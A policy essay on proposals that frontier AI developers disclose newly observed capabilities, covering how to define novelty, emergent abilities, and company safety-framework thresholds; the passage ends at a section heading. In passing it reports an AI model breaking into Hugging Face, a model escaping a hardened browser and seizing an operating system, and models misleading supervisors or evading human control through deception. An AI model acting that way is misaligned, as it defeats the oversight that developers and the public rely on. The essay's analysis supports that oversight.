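# Mandatory Disclosure of Newly Observed AI Capabilities

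## The proposal and the information gap behind it

Mandatory disclosure of newly observed AI capabilities is a proposed duty on frontier developers, the companies that train AI models that are among the most capable. It would require them to report an important new capability when they first observe it in one of their models, whether or not they plan to sell the model. Daniel Kokotajlo and Dean W. Ball proposed it in *4 Ways to Advance Transparency in Frontier AI Development*, an essay published in TIME magazine in October 2024.

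In one short paragraph, they propose that the public should learn when a developer first observes that a model has reached a "novel and major capability", as measured by the developer's own safety plan. The developer would share only that the model has the capability, not how the model acquired it. The federal AI Safety Institute, which tests AI models and has since become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), could make the announcement, which would let the developer stay anonymous.

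In this debate, a capability is what a model can do with given tools and effort, rather than what it tends to do. A model that could break into a bank's network but refuses whenever a user asks still has the capability. The proposal's "safety plan" is what most people in the field now call a safety framework, a document in which a developer publicly lists dangerous capabilities and the safeguards required for each.

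The essay proposes three further measures. Developers would publish the document that describes how they want their models to behave. They would also publish a safety case, which gives their reasons for believing that their systems will not cause a catastrophe. And the law would protect employees who report violations or extreme risks. Kokotajlo and Ball thought that each measure could be a law or a voluntary promise, and that each would do some good on its own.

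### Why two opponents agreed

Kokotajlo worked at OpenAI for about two years, mostly on forecasting and policy, and left in April 2024 after losing hope that the company would handle far more powerful AI responsibly. He risked losing his shares by refusing to sign exit papers that would have barred him from criticising the company. By the time of the essay, he was running the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Ball was a research fellow at the Mercatus Center, a free-market think tank, and later became a White House adviser on AI.

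Kokotajlo had supported SB 1047, a California bill that would have placed safety duties on the developers of the largest models, and Ball was one of its better-known critics. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, a few weeks before the essay came out, and the two still disagreed about its merits when they wrote the essay.

Ball and Kokotajlo explained their reasons for wanting disclosure more clearly in a long podcast interview, The Cognitive Revolution's *AGI Lab Transparency Requirements & Whistleblower Protections*. Ball doubted that anyone could write useful rules for the next few years of AI and wanted the industry mostly to govern itself, with private evaluators as a check. He thought lawmakers could instead improve the information that companies, employees and officials act on, which would give all of them better incentives. Kokotajlo wanted to go much further, with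 regulation that moves decisions about frontier AI away from companies and towards government and the public. He saw disclosure as groundwork for this, since a public that knows what is happening can pass more competent laws later. He said that if legislators were to mandate only one thing, it should be the transparency measures.

Ball and Kokotajlo agreed on disclosure as a first step, though they hoped it would lead to different outcomes. Their agreement is decent evidence that disclosure can win support across a political divide. It is weaker evidence about whether disclosure would work, and no evidence about what a government should do after receiving a worrying report, which the two would probably disagree about again.

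### The argument

The case for mandatory disclosure starts from uncertainty about AI's future. Kokotajlo and Ball observed that serious forecasts of its effect over the coming decade ranged from something like word processing, to something like the smartphone or the internet, to machines more capable than people in general. Part of the uncertainty arises because engineers train neural networks rather than program them line by line, so they discover what a model can do only after making it, and may be surprised. They do this through elicitation, which uses prompting, tools, extra computation and fine-tuning (further training on a narrower task) to draw out the most a model can do. What a developer can report under a duty to disclose observed capabilities therefore depends a good deal on how thoroughly it has tested for them.

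Advanced research had moved into a handful of companies (the essay names OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepMind and Meta), which, in a break with the past, rarely published it. The companies had also begun to keep some research secret from their own staff. Nathan Labenz, who hosted the interview, had heard that staff were learning of some research projects only shortly before launch. Kokotajlo agreed. Ball had the same impression and expected tighter security to make the problem worse.

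Each of these companies had also said that AI policy should come out of open, democratic deliberation. Kokotajlo and Ball pointed out that people cannot deliberate about something when they do not know what it is. A badly informed public might back harmful laws, or might do nothing when a response was needed. METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, has given a small example of how such knowledge helps. People who know that image generators can produce photorealistic pictures of any scene can distrust pictures accordingly, while anyone with such a generator can fool people who do not know this.

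The last part of the argument is about power. The TIME essay warns that developers could build world-changing systems more or less in secret, and that knowledge of them might stay within the companies and perhaps the top of the American government. Kokotajlo and Ball called this incompatible with a republican form of government. In the interview, Kokotajlo said the danger arises because a training run costs billions of dollars, the finished model costs very little to copy, and whoever owns the computers decides who gets a copy. Ball's nightmare was a superintelligence held only by an intelligence agency, a trading firm and a drug company.

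The concerns about democracy and about power lead to somewhat different designs. If the aim were only to help officials make competent policy, a confidential report to a government office would achieve much of it. But such a report does little about the concentration of power, because it leaves the knowledge with the two groups that Kokotajlo and Ball were worried about. Their conclusion that the *public* should know rests mainly on the argument about power, so a reader who finds that argument overwrought could reasonably accept confidential reporting instead.

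METR's essay gives another reason for early disclosure, which does not depend on any theory of democracy. It concerns internal deployment, a company's use of its own model, often before release. Thieves can steal an unreleased model, employees can misuse it, and the model itself may pursue goals that nobody intended while it works on the company's systems. Tests run just before release come too late for all of these risks. METR concluded that developers should test for dangerous capabilities before widespread internal use at the latest, and should have a stated policy for disclosing what they find, though it did not ask them to announce every finding immediately.

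### How it would work

Ball gave the example of Anthropic, which sorts models into AI Safety Levels and whose models were then at level 2. If the company saw a model reach level 3 and was "really convinced of it", there would be some channel for telling the public and the government. The notice would not explain how the company had got there. It could be very short, because anyone could look up what the company associates with level 3. Such a notice would be of little use if the developer had not published its definitions, so Ball added a condition that the one-paragraph version leaves implicit, which is that every developer would have to publish a safety framework. Most had done so by then, but not all.

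Ball kept the notice so bare because he did not want to turn a company's intellectual property into public property. He thought this would weaken the incentive to do the research, and that the secrets mattered for national security and economic competition.

Ball's spoken example also starts the clock later than the written proposal does, when the developer is convinced of the capability rather than when it "first observes" it. The difference would matter in a statute, because a surprising test result can take weeks to confirm, and a company that wanted to delay disclosure could remain unconvinced for some time.

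### The gap in late 2026

When the essay appeared, secretly built systems were mostly hypothetical, but it is now fairly easy to give examples. On 9 November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced the strongest Claude model now on sale. Fifteen days later, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) cited more than two dozen sources in reporting that both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than anything they had released. One of these, a research version of Claude, had helped an Anthropic mathematician prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had gone unproved for more than 150 years. Outsiders learned what that model could do because someone published the proof. In December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that unreleased models had also led them to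 weaknesses in cryptography that protects the internet, but they withheld the exact dates of discovery.

According to Mills, people at both companies were debating whether to stop releasing their most advanced models and use them only internally. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company's responsibility begins in training. If developers did this, the documents that now accompany a release would no longer cover their most advanced models.

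The best-documented case is a model that Anthropic calls Model 2, which the company described in August 2026 in its *Risk Report* (2026). Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) summarized the main facts. Model 2 appeared to be stronger than Mythos 5, then the company's top model. Staff were using it "heavily" for coding, autonomous agent work and data generation, and the company had no plans to release it. Anthropic told Axios that it routinely trains exploratory versions it does not intend to release, and that Model 2 was one of them.

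Anthropic disclosed an unreleased model voluntarily, which can be read as a sign that no law is needed, but it also chose when to do so. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) notes that these reports come out every three to six months and that this one ran to 186 pages. Anthropic was already using Model 2 in its daily work by the time the report appeared.

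It is also unclear whether the 2024 proposal would have required a report on Model 2. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* quotes the company's judgement that the model was "somewhat more capable than Mythos 5" and that the improvement was smaller than the one between two earlier models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview. Improvement at many tasks may not count as a new capability. Anthropic was also less sure of its assessment than in earlier reports, because its most concrete tests no longer registered gains in the models' capabilities.

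### Incident reports, system cards and licences

A capability report is easy to confuse with other things that developers already produce, or that legislators have asked of them.

An incident report follows an event, such as a break-in, an injury, or an agent's escape from its test environment. A capability report could be prompted by a test result alone, such as a model passing a difficult test on an isolated computer without harming anyone. News coverage and databases tend to conflate the two. The OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries, runs an automated monitor of AI incidents, and its entry *Anthropic Raises AI Misalignment and Cybersecurity Risk in Latest Model Report* (2026) classifies the disclosure of Model 2 as an "incident or hazard". This confusion does little harm in a database but would do more in a statute, because a duty to report only incidents would let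 a developer stay silent about a dangerous ability until someone had used it.

A developer publishes a system card with a model to describe its tests, abilities and risks. The card for Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic published in September 2026, gives the company's judgement on whether the model could help to develop novel biological weapons, how far it speeds up AI research, and how likely it is to cause a catastrophe by acting against its developers' intentions. A capability report would contain far less. But a card normally appears only when a model is released, and sometimes it is late or missing. Transformer's *We need to know what's happening with AI* reports that in 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before publishing its safety results, and that OpenAI published no card for GPT-4.1. A card can also come earlier, as when Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview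 described a model that was not generally available. Even so, a card describes a model on a given date, and better elicitation may reveal a new capability in the same model months later.

Kokotajlo and Ball wanted developers to disclose information without needing a licence to continue their work. They wrote that even the safety cases, the most demanding documents on their list, would need no regulator's approval. A developer that files a capability report can keep training, using and selling the model. This is much of why Ball could support the idea, but it is also the idea's main limitation, since a report on its own prevents nothing. Labenz liked the proposals but thought the law should also require outside testing.

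### What a disclosure regime has to settle

A paragraph in a magazine can leave a lot open. Anyone who wants to turn it into a law, or into a promise that outsiders can check, has to decide:

1. What makes a capability new, and whether that means new to the developer, to the public or to the world.
2. What makes it major enough to act as the trigger, the condition that obliges the developer to report.
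3. How hard developers must look, and with what methods of elicitation.
4. When the report is due, which largely fixes the warning time: how long others have to prepare before the same capability is in wider use.
5. Who receives it.
6. How much it reveals beyond the bare fact.
7. Whether it names the developer.
8. What legal force the duty has, and how far existing statutes already impose it.
9. How anyone would notice that a developer had seen something and kept quiet.

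## When a capability counts as new

Kokotajlo and Ball did not define "novel" in their TIME essay. They relied on the developer's own safety plan, which suggests a narrow reading in which a capability is new the first time one of the developer's models crosses a threshold in the developer's safety framework. This reading would be easy to apply and would produce only a few reports a year, but nothing outside the framework could count as new. A developer whose framework covered only weapons, hacking and automated AI research would never have to report an advance in mathematics, and it could reduce what it had to report by removing areas from the framework. A broader definition has to specify what the capability is compared with and which aspect of the model's performance has to change.

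### Compared with what

Whether a capability counts as new depends on what it is compared with. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) collects results from a test of adding and subtracting three-digit numbers and multiplying two-digit ones. Google's smaller LaMDA models got almost none of the answers right, but the version with 68 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) did far better than chance. The ability was new compared with the smaller LaMDA models. If Google had no other model that could do it, the ability was also new to the developer. It was not new among AI models, because OpenAI's GPT-3 could already do it with 13 billion parameters, or among machines in general, because pocket calculators had done it for decades.

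The choice of baseline would change how much a law requires developers to disclose. If they had to compare each model with its predecessor, a company that trains many exploratory versions, as Anthropic says it does, would find something new in most of them. Comparing a model with everything that people or machines have ever done would exclude too much. Much of the worry about AI is that a machine might do cheaply what a few experts can already do. Under this baseline, a model that could talk a beginner through making a known nerve agent would not count as having a new capability.

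A developer cannot compare its model with all others, because it cannot test its rivals' unreleased models. Comparing it with publicly released models is workable, and suits the aim of giving warning because it identifies abilities that outsiders do not yet have. However, once one company sold a model with a given ability, no later developer would have to report that ability, even if it was about to publish its model's parameters for anyone to download.

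The remaining option is to compare a model with the developer's own earlier models. The developer knows what those models could do, and the reports would show how many companies have a capability, which matters to anyone who shares Kokotajlo's concern about concentrated power. Companies that are catching up would file some dull reports. This is probably still the best default, especially if each report also says whether any public model can do the same.

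Whether an ability counts as new depends as much on how it is worded as on the baseline. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) traces six months of AI results in mathematics. OpenAI announced in May 2026 that a model had resolved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, and in September that it had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the Millennium Prize problems. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed in November. "Settling a fairly famous open problem" was therefore new in May, "settling a Millennium Prize problem" in September, and "proving the Riemann hypothesis" in November. Abilities need to be described before the results exist, because a developer that wanted to report less could otherwise describe them so broadly that later advances would not seem new.

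### What has to change

The simplest change is a first success, but a model that succeeds once in a hundred attempts is very different from one that rarely fails. An ability can also become faster, cheaper to use, or less dependent on a skilled person's help. These changes need not happen together. In August 2026, Anthropic asked Claude to attempt the Riemann hypothesis, and said the model produced a lesser result as a by-product. According to Scientific American, the people supervising it did little more than encourage it. In October, OpenAI released 377 results, most of them from a single prompt, whereas the November proof took months of work under an expert's guidance. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, repeats this contrast from Quanta Magazine. The problems got harder over the autumn, but the most famous result needed more human help than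 the earlier ones.

A definition also has to say what counts as "the model". In August, Claude tried 650 ideas that failed, and it had 60 other agents running under it check its approaches. A developer that asked a single copy and read only its first answer would have seen much less. Instructions alone can also make a large difference. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the example of models improving sharply at adding large numbers once users prompted them to work step by step.

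### Capabilities, achievements and tendencies

A capability exists even when nobody is using it. *Capabilities* (Beverley, Limbaugh and colleagues, 2024) treats it as a kind of disposition, like a car's disposition to respond well on ice, which the car has even when there is no ice. An achievement is one occasion when the disposition is displayed. A model therefore usually has a capability before the first achievement, and the date in a developer's report is when the developer discovered it. *Capabilities* reserves the word "capability" for dispositions whose exercise we have an interest in. On this account, nobody can list a model's new capabilities without first deciding which tasks matter.

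A single failure tells us less about a system's abilities than a single success, which shows that the system could do the task at least once under the conditions at the time. GPT-3 did no better than chance on a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, and its developers suggested that the model's design might be the cause. Wei and colleagues recount that PaLM, a much larger Google model, later passed the test without the suggested design changes. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) recommends that researchers retest, on each new model, any finding that AI agents cannot do something.

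*Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) assumes in its statistical model that more of a capability never makes success less likely, whereas an AI can have too much or too little of a tendency, such as a willingness to take risks. A minimum level is therefore a sensible threshold for a capability but often a poor one for a tendency. If a developer found that its model was inclined to mislead its supervisors, that would be worth reporting, but a duty confined to capabilities would cover only the finding that the model could mislead them.

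### The debate about sudden abilities

If capabilities appeared suddenly, each would have a clear date. Many researchers once thought large language models gained capabilities this way. Wei and colleagues called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could predict it by extending the trend from the smaller models. Performance stays close to chance up to some scale and then rises. Wei and colleagues listed dozens of examples, from arithmetic to answering questions in Persian.

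They also saw a possible flaw in the evidence. Many tests give no credit for a partly correct answer, which can make a run of small improvements look like a leap. They found that the probability models gave to the right answer rose even at sizes where the test scores were flat. They thought this did not explain every case, and it did not let them predict when an ability would appear.

In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, made that flaw the main explanation. They found that more than 92% of the emergent abilities that researchers had identified in BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tests, appeared under just two scoring rules, both all-or-nothing. Their explanation is short. Suppose that a model gets each token (a word, part of a word or a digit) right with probability *p*, and that the answer has *L* tokens. If errors are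 independent, the chance of a perfect answer is roughly

*p^L*

and for a long answer this stays near zero until *p* is high, and then rises fast.

"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" tested whether an ability can seem to emerge suddenly because of how outputs are scored. Models from the GPT-3 family improved suddenly at arithmetic under strict scoring, but gradually when the same outputs were scored by the number of wrong digits. Even the smaller models did better than chance under strict scoring when the test included many more questions. The paper also applied a harsh scoring rule to image networks that nobody had thought of as emergent, and they too appeared to gain abilities suddenly.

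Later work has restored part of the original claim. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) rescored two exam-style tests with measures that give partial credit, and still found that performance began to rise only once the model's overall prediction error in training had fallen below a certain level. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025), researchers repeatedly trained models to add, each time from a different random starting point. The results fell into separate clusters even under a continuous measure, so chance may partly determine whether a training run produces an ability. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) describes a way to predict such changes, but acknowledges that it is unproven for frontier models, because nobody knows the early signs of most capabilities that cause concern.

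The scoring rule seems to explain many of the jumps, but not all. This matters less for disclosure than one might expect, because a developer can see a smooth underlying trend only if it is measuring it. The all-or-nothing score is also sometimes the more relevant one, since an attacker who needs twenty steps to get into a network gains little from completing nineteen.

### One ability, several dates

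Suppose a developer trains four models in a year, each a little better than the last at the individual steps of a 20-step task. A mistake at any step ruins the result. If the steps are independent, the chance of completing the task correctly is the accuracy per step raised to the power of 20.

| Model | Accuracy per step | Success on the 20-step task |
|---|---|---|
| January | 0.80 | 1% |
| April | 0.85 | 4% |
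| July | 0.90 | 12% |
| October | 0.95 | 36% |

Accuracy per step rises by the same amount each time, and the model does not clearly acquire the ability in any one month. If one success is enough to count, the date depends on how often the developer tries. The January model has an 11% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts and a 69% chance in a hundred. If the model has to succeed one time in ten, the ability was new in July. If it has to succeed half the time, even the October model lacks the ability, because that requires an accuracy of nearly 0.97 per step.

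Tools could change the date again. In January, the developer could have given its model a program that spots each failed step and allows one more try. This would have raised the model's accuracy per step from 0.80 to 0.96 and its success rate on the whole task to 44%, which is higher than the October model's rate without the program.

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) applies the same arithmetic in reverse to find how long a task a model can finish. A model that gets each step right 80% of the time has an even chance of completing a task of about 3 steps. At 95% accuracy the length rises to about 13 steps, and at 99% to about 69. Gains that look minor on a single-step test can therefore matter a great deal over a long task. These numbers are only illustrative because they assume independent errors, whereas real agents sometimes notice a mistake and sometimes build on it.

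A usable rule would set the required success rate, the number of attempts allowed and the tools available before testing begins. A capability would count as new on the date a model first met those conditions. How high to set the success rate is more a question of importance than of novelty.

### Three hard cases

The day after the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released the proof of the Riemann hypothesis as 17 million lines of computer code, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified that it was correct. The result was new by most baselines. The nearest earlier AI result was OpenAI's proof in October of a weaker statement, the quasi-Riemann hypothesis. In Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026), the mathematician Maksym Radziwiłł said that the vast majority of the full hypothesis's consequences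 already follow from the weaker one. Someone who cared mainly about consequences could fairly date the advance to October.

The comparison with all human work is less stable, because its result can change even when the AI does not. On the day of Alpöge's announcement, another mathematician posted a 940-page draft proof by Alessandro Maria Masullo, who had written it without AI and shown it to colleagues months earlier. Readers soon reported problems in the draft. If it had been sound, the AI proof might no longer have counted as new to the world.

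It is harder to say whose capability the proof demonstrates. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes at length a letter in which Alpöge describes combining two ideas in a simplified setting. "I guided us to the right situation", Alpöge wrote, and from there Claude pulled ahead. According to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, this result, unlike other recent ones, seems to have required the expertise of the person guiding the AI. The statement "Claude can prove the Riemann hypothesis" would therefore mislead readers who took it to mean that Claude needed only to be given the question.

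A developer should still report a capability that depends on an expert's help, because a government or a rich criminal group can hire experts. The report should state how much help the model had. It should also draw only modest conclusions, since, as Williams points out, the skill may not extend far beyond mathematics and coding.

Suppose one model can find a certain kind of software flaw for $10,000, and its successor can do it for $1,000. A definition based on a first success would not count this as a new capability. But where it is easy to tell whether an attempt has worked, reliability and price are partly interchangeable. In the 20-step example, the January model needs about 87 attempts per success on average, and the October model needs fewer than 3. If each attempt costs the same, a success has become about 31 times cheaper. It would be odd for a law to treat that improvement as a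 new capability but ignore a direct tenfold price cut. One remedy is to include a budget in the capability's description, such as "finds flaws of this kind for under $2,000", so that a large enough price cut can count as a new capability.

Users can find an ability months after a model's release. OpenAI described GPT-3 in 2020, for example, and in 2022 other researchers reported that it could solve reasoning problems when prompted to write out its reasoning first, without worked examples. Wei and colleagues list this as an emergent ability. In *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues recommended that developers repeat their risk assessments when significant information comes to light after release.

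The 2024 proposal is unclear about whether the duty covers models already on sale. Its heading refers to "in-development capabilities", which would exclude them, but its text starts the duty when a developer "first observes" the capability, which could include learning of it from a user. The broader reading is better. The report would come too late to give a head start over users who had already found the capability, but it would inform everyone else, including companies whose own models might respond to the same technique. The developer would also have to try the technique on its older models, because otherwise it might credit the latest model with an ability that came from a better prompt.

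### A definition without novelty

A reporting system can define reportable capabilities without requiring them to be new. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (O'Brien, Ee et al., 2024), which proposes one such system, takes its definition from Executive Order 14110, President Biden's 2023 order on AI. The definition covers high performance at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy, or public health or safety. The order gives three examples: making it much easier for non-experts to develop or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; enabling powerful cyberattacks by automatically finding and exploiting software flaws; and evading human control through deception.

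This avoids most of the trouble over baselines. It can cover the second company to reach an ability as well as the first, and abilities that users find as well as those the developer finds. It still requires one comparison, between how easily non-experts can make weapons with the AI's help and how easily they otherwise could. A large fall in price might meet that test. The Riemann proof would probably not qualify, because proving a theorem is not itself a serious risk, even if the skill behind it might be useful for something that is.

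The main drawback of this definition is that once one model qualifies, every later model that is as good will too, with no way to distinguish the first report of a capability from later ones. The definition is also loose, and many of the experts whom O'Brien and colleagues interviewed volunteered that existing definitions were too vague. According to the proposal, vagueness could lead companies to report too much, to avoid liability, or too little, if they doubt that the law protects what they report. Even the term "dual-use" is ambiguous, since some writers use it for things with both civilian and military applications, and others for things that can do both good and harm. O'Brien and colleagues don't count a model's propensity to cause extreme harm as a capability, but they note that information about it may still be worth sharing.

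The two approaches work better together. A list of dangerous or otherwise important tasks can determine what developers should report, and novelty can determine when. A developer would report when it first learns that any of its models can do a listed task at a stated success rate, within a stated budget and with a stated amount of help. The table applies the separate definitions to the four examples.

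| What counts as new | Riemann proof | 20-step task, from 1% to 36% | Same ability, a tenth of the price | Found by users after release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better than the model's predecessor | Yes | Yes | Only if price counts | Only if older models fail with the same technique |
| First success for the developer | Yes | Depends on how often it tested earlier models | No | Yes, when the developer learns of it |
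| Beyond every public model | Yes | Depends on rivals' models | No, if the earlier model was public | No, the model is already public |
| Beyond anything people or machines have done | Yes, as Masullo's draft had problems | Depends on the task | No | Depends on the task |
| Works at least half the time | Unknown from one success | No | No change | Depends on the technique |
| Much cheaper per success | No earlier success to compare | Yes, about 31 times | Yes, 10 times | Depends on the technique |
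| Works without expert help | No | Yes, if the model works alone | No change | Depends on how skilled the users were |
| Dual-use capability, new or not | Probably not | If the task is dangerous | If the task is dangerous | If the task is dangerous |

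## When a capability is major enough to report

A law that lists important tasks also needs to set the level of ability at which developers must report each one. It could adopt the thresholds in each developer's own safety framework, as Kokotajlo and Ball suggested. It could also specify a score on a particular test, or have a government agency write the thresholds. Instead of listing tasks, a law could require a report whenever a model's general capability jumps by more than a set amount.

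### The thresholds companies have set

If the law relies on companies' own frameworks, each company decides which abilities count, where the thresholds lie and whether a model has reached one. Such a framework has already led to at least one report much like the kind Ball described. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI told the public about Astra, a model it had not yet released, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). The night before, the company had concluded that it could not rule out that Astra had reached "Critical", the highest level for hacking in its framework. On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model met the threshold, and it released the model two days later.

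METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) found capability thresholds in nine of the twelve company frameworks that existed at the time. The table summarizes the thresholds in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026).

| | Anthropic, July 2026 | OpenAI, April 2025 | Google DeepMind, April 2026 |
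|---|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Lower: significantly helps people with basic technical training to make and use weapons that could cause a catastrophe. Higher: replaces the scarce experts needed to develop novel ones | High: helps novices to create known threats. Critical: helps an expert to develop a highly dangerous new one, or makes a biological threat from start to finish without human help | Lower: helps actors with low to medium resources enough to risk "significant" harm. Higher: the same, with "severe" harm |
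| Cybersecurity | No threshold in this policy | High: automates whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or finds and exploits useful flaws. Critical: does this for unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems, or carries out novel attacks when given only a goal | Helps with high-impact attacks enough to add expected harm on a severe scale |
| AI research | Could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or AI progress doubles in speed, plausibly because of automation | High: is worth a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant to every researcher. Critical: is a superhuman research agent, or delivers a new generation of model in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 | Has substantially accelerated AI progress, or could fully automate any of Google's AI research teams at about the same cost |

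The companies measure a model's help against different baselines. OpenAI's threshold for novices uses the tools available in 2021, Google DeepMind uses a world without generative AI, and Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons assumes access to the best AI models of 2023. A baseline fixed in the past has a clear advantage for disclosure because the threshold does not rise as public models improve.

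The wording also varies in precision. OpenAI counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if the economic damage runs to hundreds of billions of dollars. In *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a researcher at GovAI, an AI policy institute, criticizes Google DeepMind for not explaining how "significant" harm differs from "severe" harm, even though this is the only difference between its two thresholds for weapons.

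Even OpenAI's relatively concrete cyber threshold requires judgement, because someone has to decide how many systems are "many". For Astra, OpenAI combined test scores with experts' assessments. The model broke out of a hardened browser's protections and gained full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user's account. OpenAI concluded from all the evidence that this was enough to meet the threshold. Another company could have asked for more examples after seeing the same results.

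The companies' thresholds for AI research differ in substance. Anthropic's speed test requires the rate of progress to double, which means two years' progress in one. A company that normally achieves a ninefold improvement in a year would have to achieve an 81-fold one. OpenAI's speed test requires progress at five times the 2024 rate, sustained for several months. If automation tripled the speed of progress at both companies, Anthropic would probably have crossed its threshold while OpenAI, on speed alone, would not. Google DeepMind gives no number, and its acceleration threshold applies only once a model "has been used" to speed up progress. Because this threshold depends on what a model has done rather than what it can do, it would give later warning than a capability test.

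### How the thresholds moved

All three companies revised their frameworks in 2025 or 2026, and some revisions changed what a duty based on them would cover. In April 2025, OpenAI simplified its levels to High and Critical and removed persuasion from its framework. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* said the company would address persuasion in other ways, including by restricting the use of its products for political campaigning. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Mowshowitz found the reasons unconvincing and pointed to the threshold OpenAI was abandoning, which concerned content persuasive enough to move almost anyone to act.

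Five months later, by contrast, Google DeepMind's *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) announced a new threshold for models that could substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings. Under a law that relied on each company's framework, Google might have to report a highly manipulative model, while OpenAI could leave an identical one unreported.

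Anthropic's policy has changed most. In March 2025, it split its AI research threshold in two, with the lower one covering models that could fully automate entry-level research. By February 2026, Anthropic had decided that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the lower threshold, but said that ruling this out was getting harder and required judgements "more subjective than we would like" (Anthropic, 2026). Two weeks later, the company rewrote the whole policy, and the July version has no threshold for entry-level research. Anthropic replaced it with regular risk reports, which it publishes whether or not a model crosses a threshold. But a reporting duty tied to the thresholds would have lost a trigger just as a model was approaching it.

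The July revision also established that Anthropic would not consider the threshold crossed if AI made research dramatically faster than it would otherwise be, but other sources of progress dwindled and the overall pace stayed the same. Anthropic wants to catch the start of runaway self-improvement, and a steady pace gives less reason to expect that. This is a reasonable way to decide when to add safeguards, but it is less suitable for deciding when to inform the public, who would presumably want to know if AI was doing most of the research at a leading company.

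The same policy has no threshold for cyberattacks, though METR listed cyber operations among the threats covered by the policy's 2025 version. Separate Anthropic documents cover legal requirements that go beyond the policy. A disclosure law that relied on the policy alone would not have required Anthropic to report the weaknesses in cryptography that it and OpenAI announced in December.

OpenAI may be next to change its thresholds. On 18 August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was replacing its framework, most of which dated from 2023, because it no longer fitted the systems OpenAI was building. Astra's status was then undecided. OpenAI applied the existing definition to Astra in September, but no law required it to.

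### Who should set them

The case for letting developers set thresholds is that they know the models, see results that outsiders do not, and can correct a badly placed threshold. In 2024, for example, Anthropic decided that its threshold for models that can copy themselves and survive independently was too low to justify stronger safeguards, so it used the threshold to trigger further testing instead. Google DeepMind can judge whether AI is accelerating its research partly by looking at its own progress, which would be hard for an outside agency to do.

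Developers do not always know what their models can do. OpenAI was not running its new monitoring on the model that broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Constantin writes that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, explained that the company had underestimated the model's abilities.

Developers also have reasons to avoid finding that a model has crossed a threshold. OpenAI's framework requires it to "halt further development" at the Critical level until it has specified adequate safeguards, so an honest finding can stop its work. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts that Anthropic's earlier policies similarly committed the company to pause if it could not put the required safeguards in place in time. The current policy makes no such unconditional promise, on the grounds that if careful companies stopped alone, the least careful would set the pace. This change weakens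 the policy as a restraint but may make it easier for the company to admit that a model has crossed a threshold.

A disclosure law could reduce this pressure by requiring developers to report before a model reaches the expensive threshold. Google DeepMind already uses "alert thresholds" to flag that a model may reach a critical level before the next full assessment. OpenAI also issued its August notice at an earlier stage, when it could not rule out the Critical level. Reporting then would burden a developer less than declaring that its model had crossed the threshold, and would give everyone else more time.

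An agency could instead set one definition for every developer, as the Moran bill (discussed later) would require. No company could then remove persuasion or hacking from the list by editing its own document. But companies could still lobby over the wording or stop training just short of the threshold, and the agency would miss any capability it had not thought to list. The agency would also have trouble keeping up, because Anthropic amended its policy four times in the five months after the February rewrite, and a single change to a government rule can easily take longer than that.

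The computing power used in training is easier to measure, but thresholds based on it go out of date too. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) cites estimates that the computing power needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. Even at the slowest rate, a model trained two years from now could match one trained today with a ninth of the computing power, and so fall below a threshold set at the amount used today.

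Some developers are willing to let others make the final decision. Anthropic writes that its recommendations would probably work best if third parties decided which developers had to justify their safety and whether their arguments were good enough. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls for stronger public institutions to test models before release. Existing rules mostly leave the definitions to companies, though the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires risk tiers to be measurable and to include at least one that the model has not yet reached.

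The most practical arrangement is probably for an agency to set a minimum list of reportable abilities, and for developers to write the detailed thresholds and publish any changes. If a developer loosened a threshold, the old one would still apply to models already in training. Developers could then correct mistakes, but they couldn't change a threshold to avoid a report they expected to have to make.

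### Why fixed scores expire

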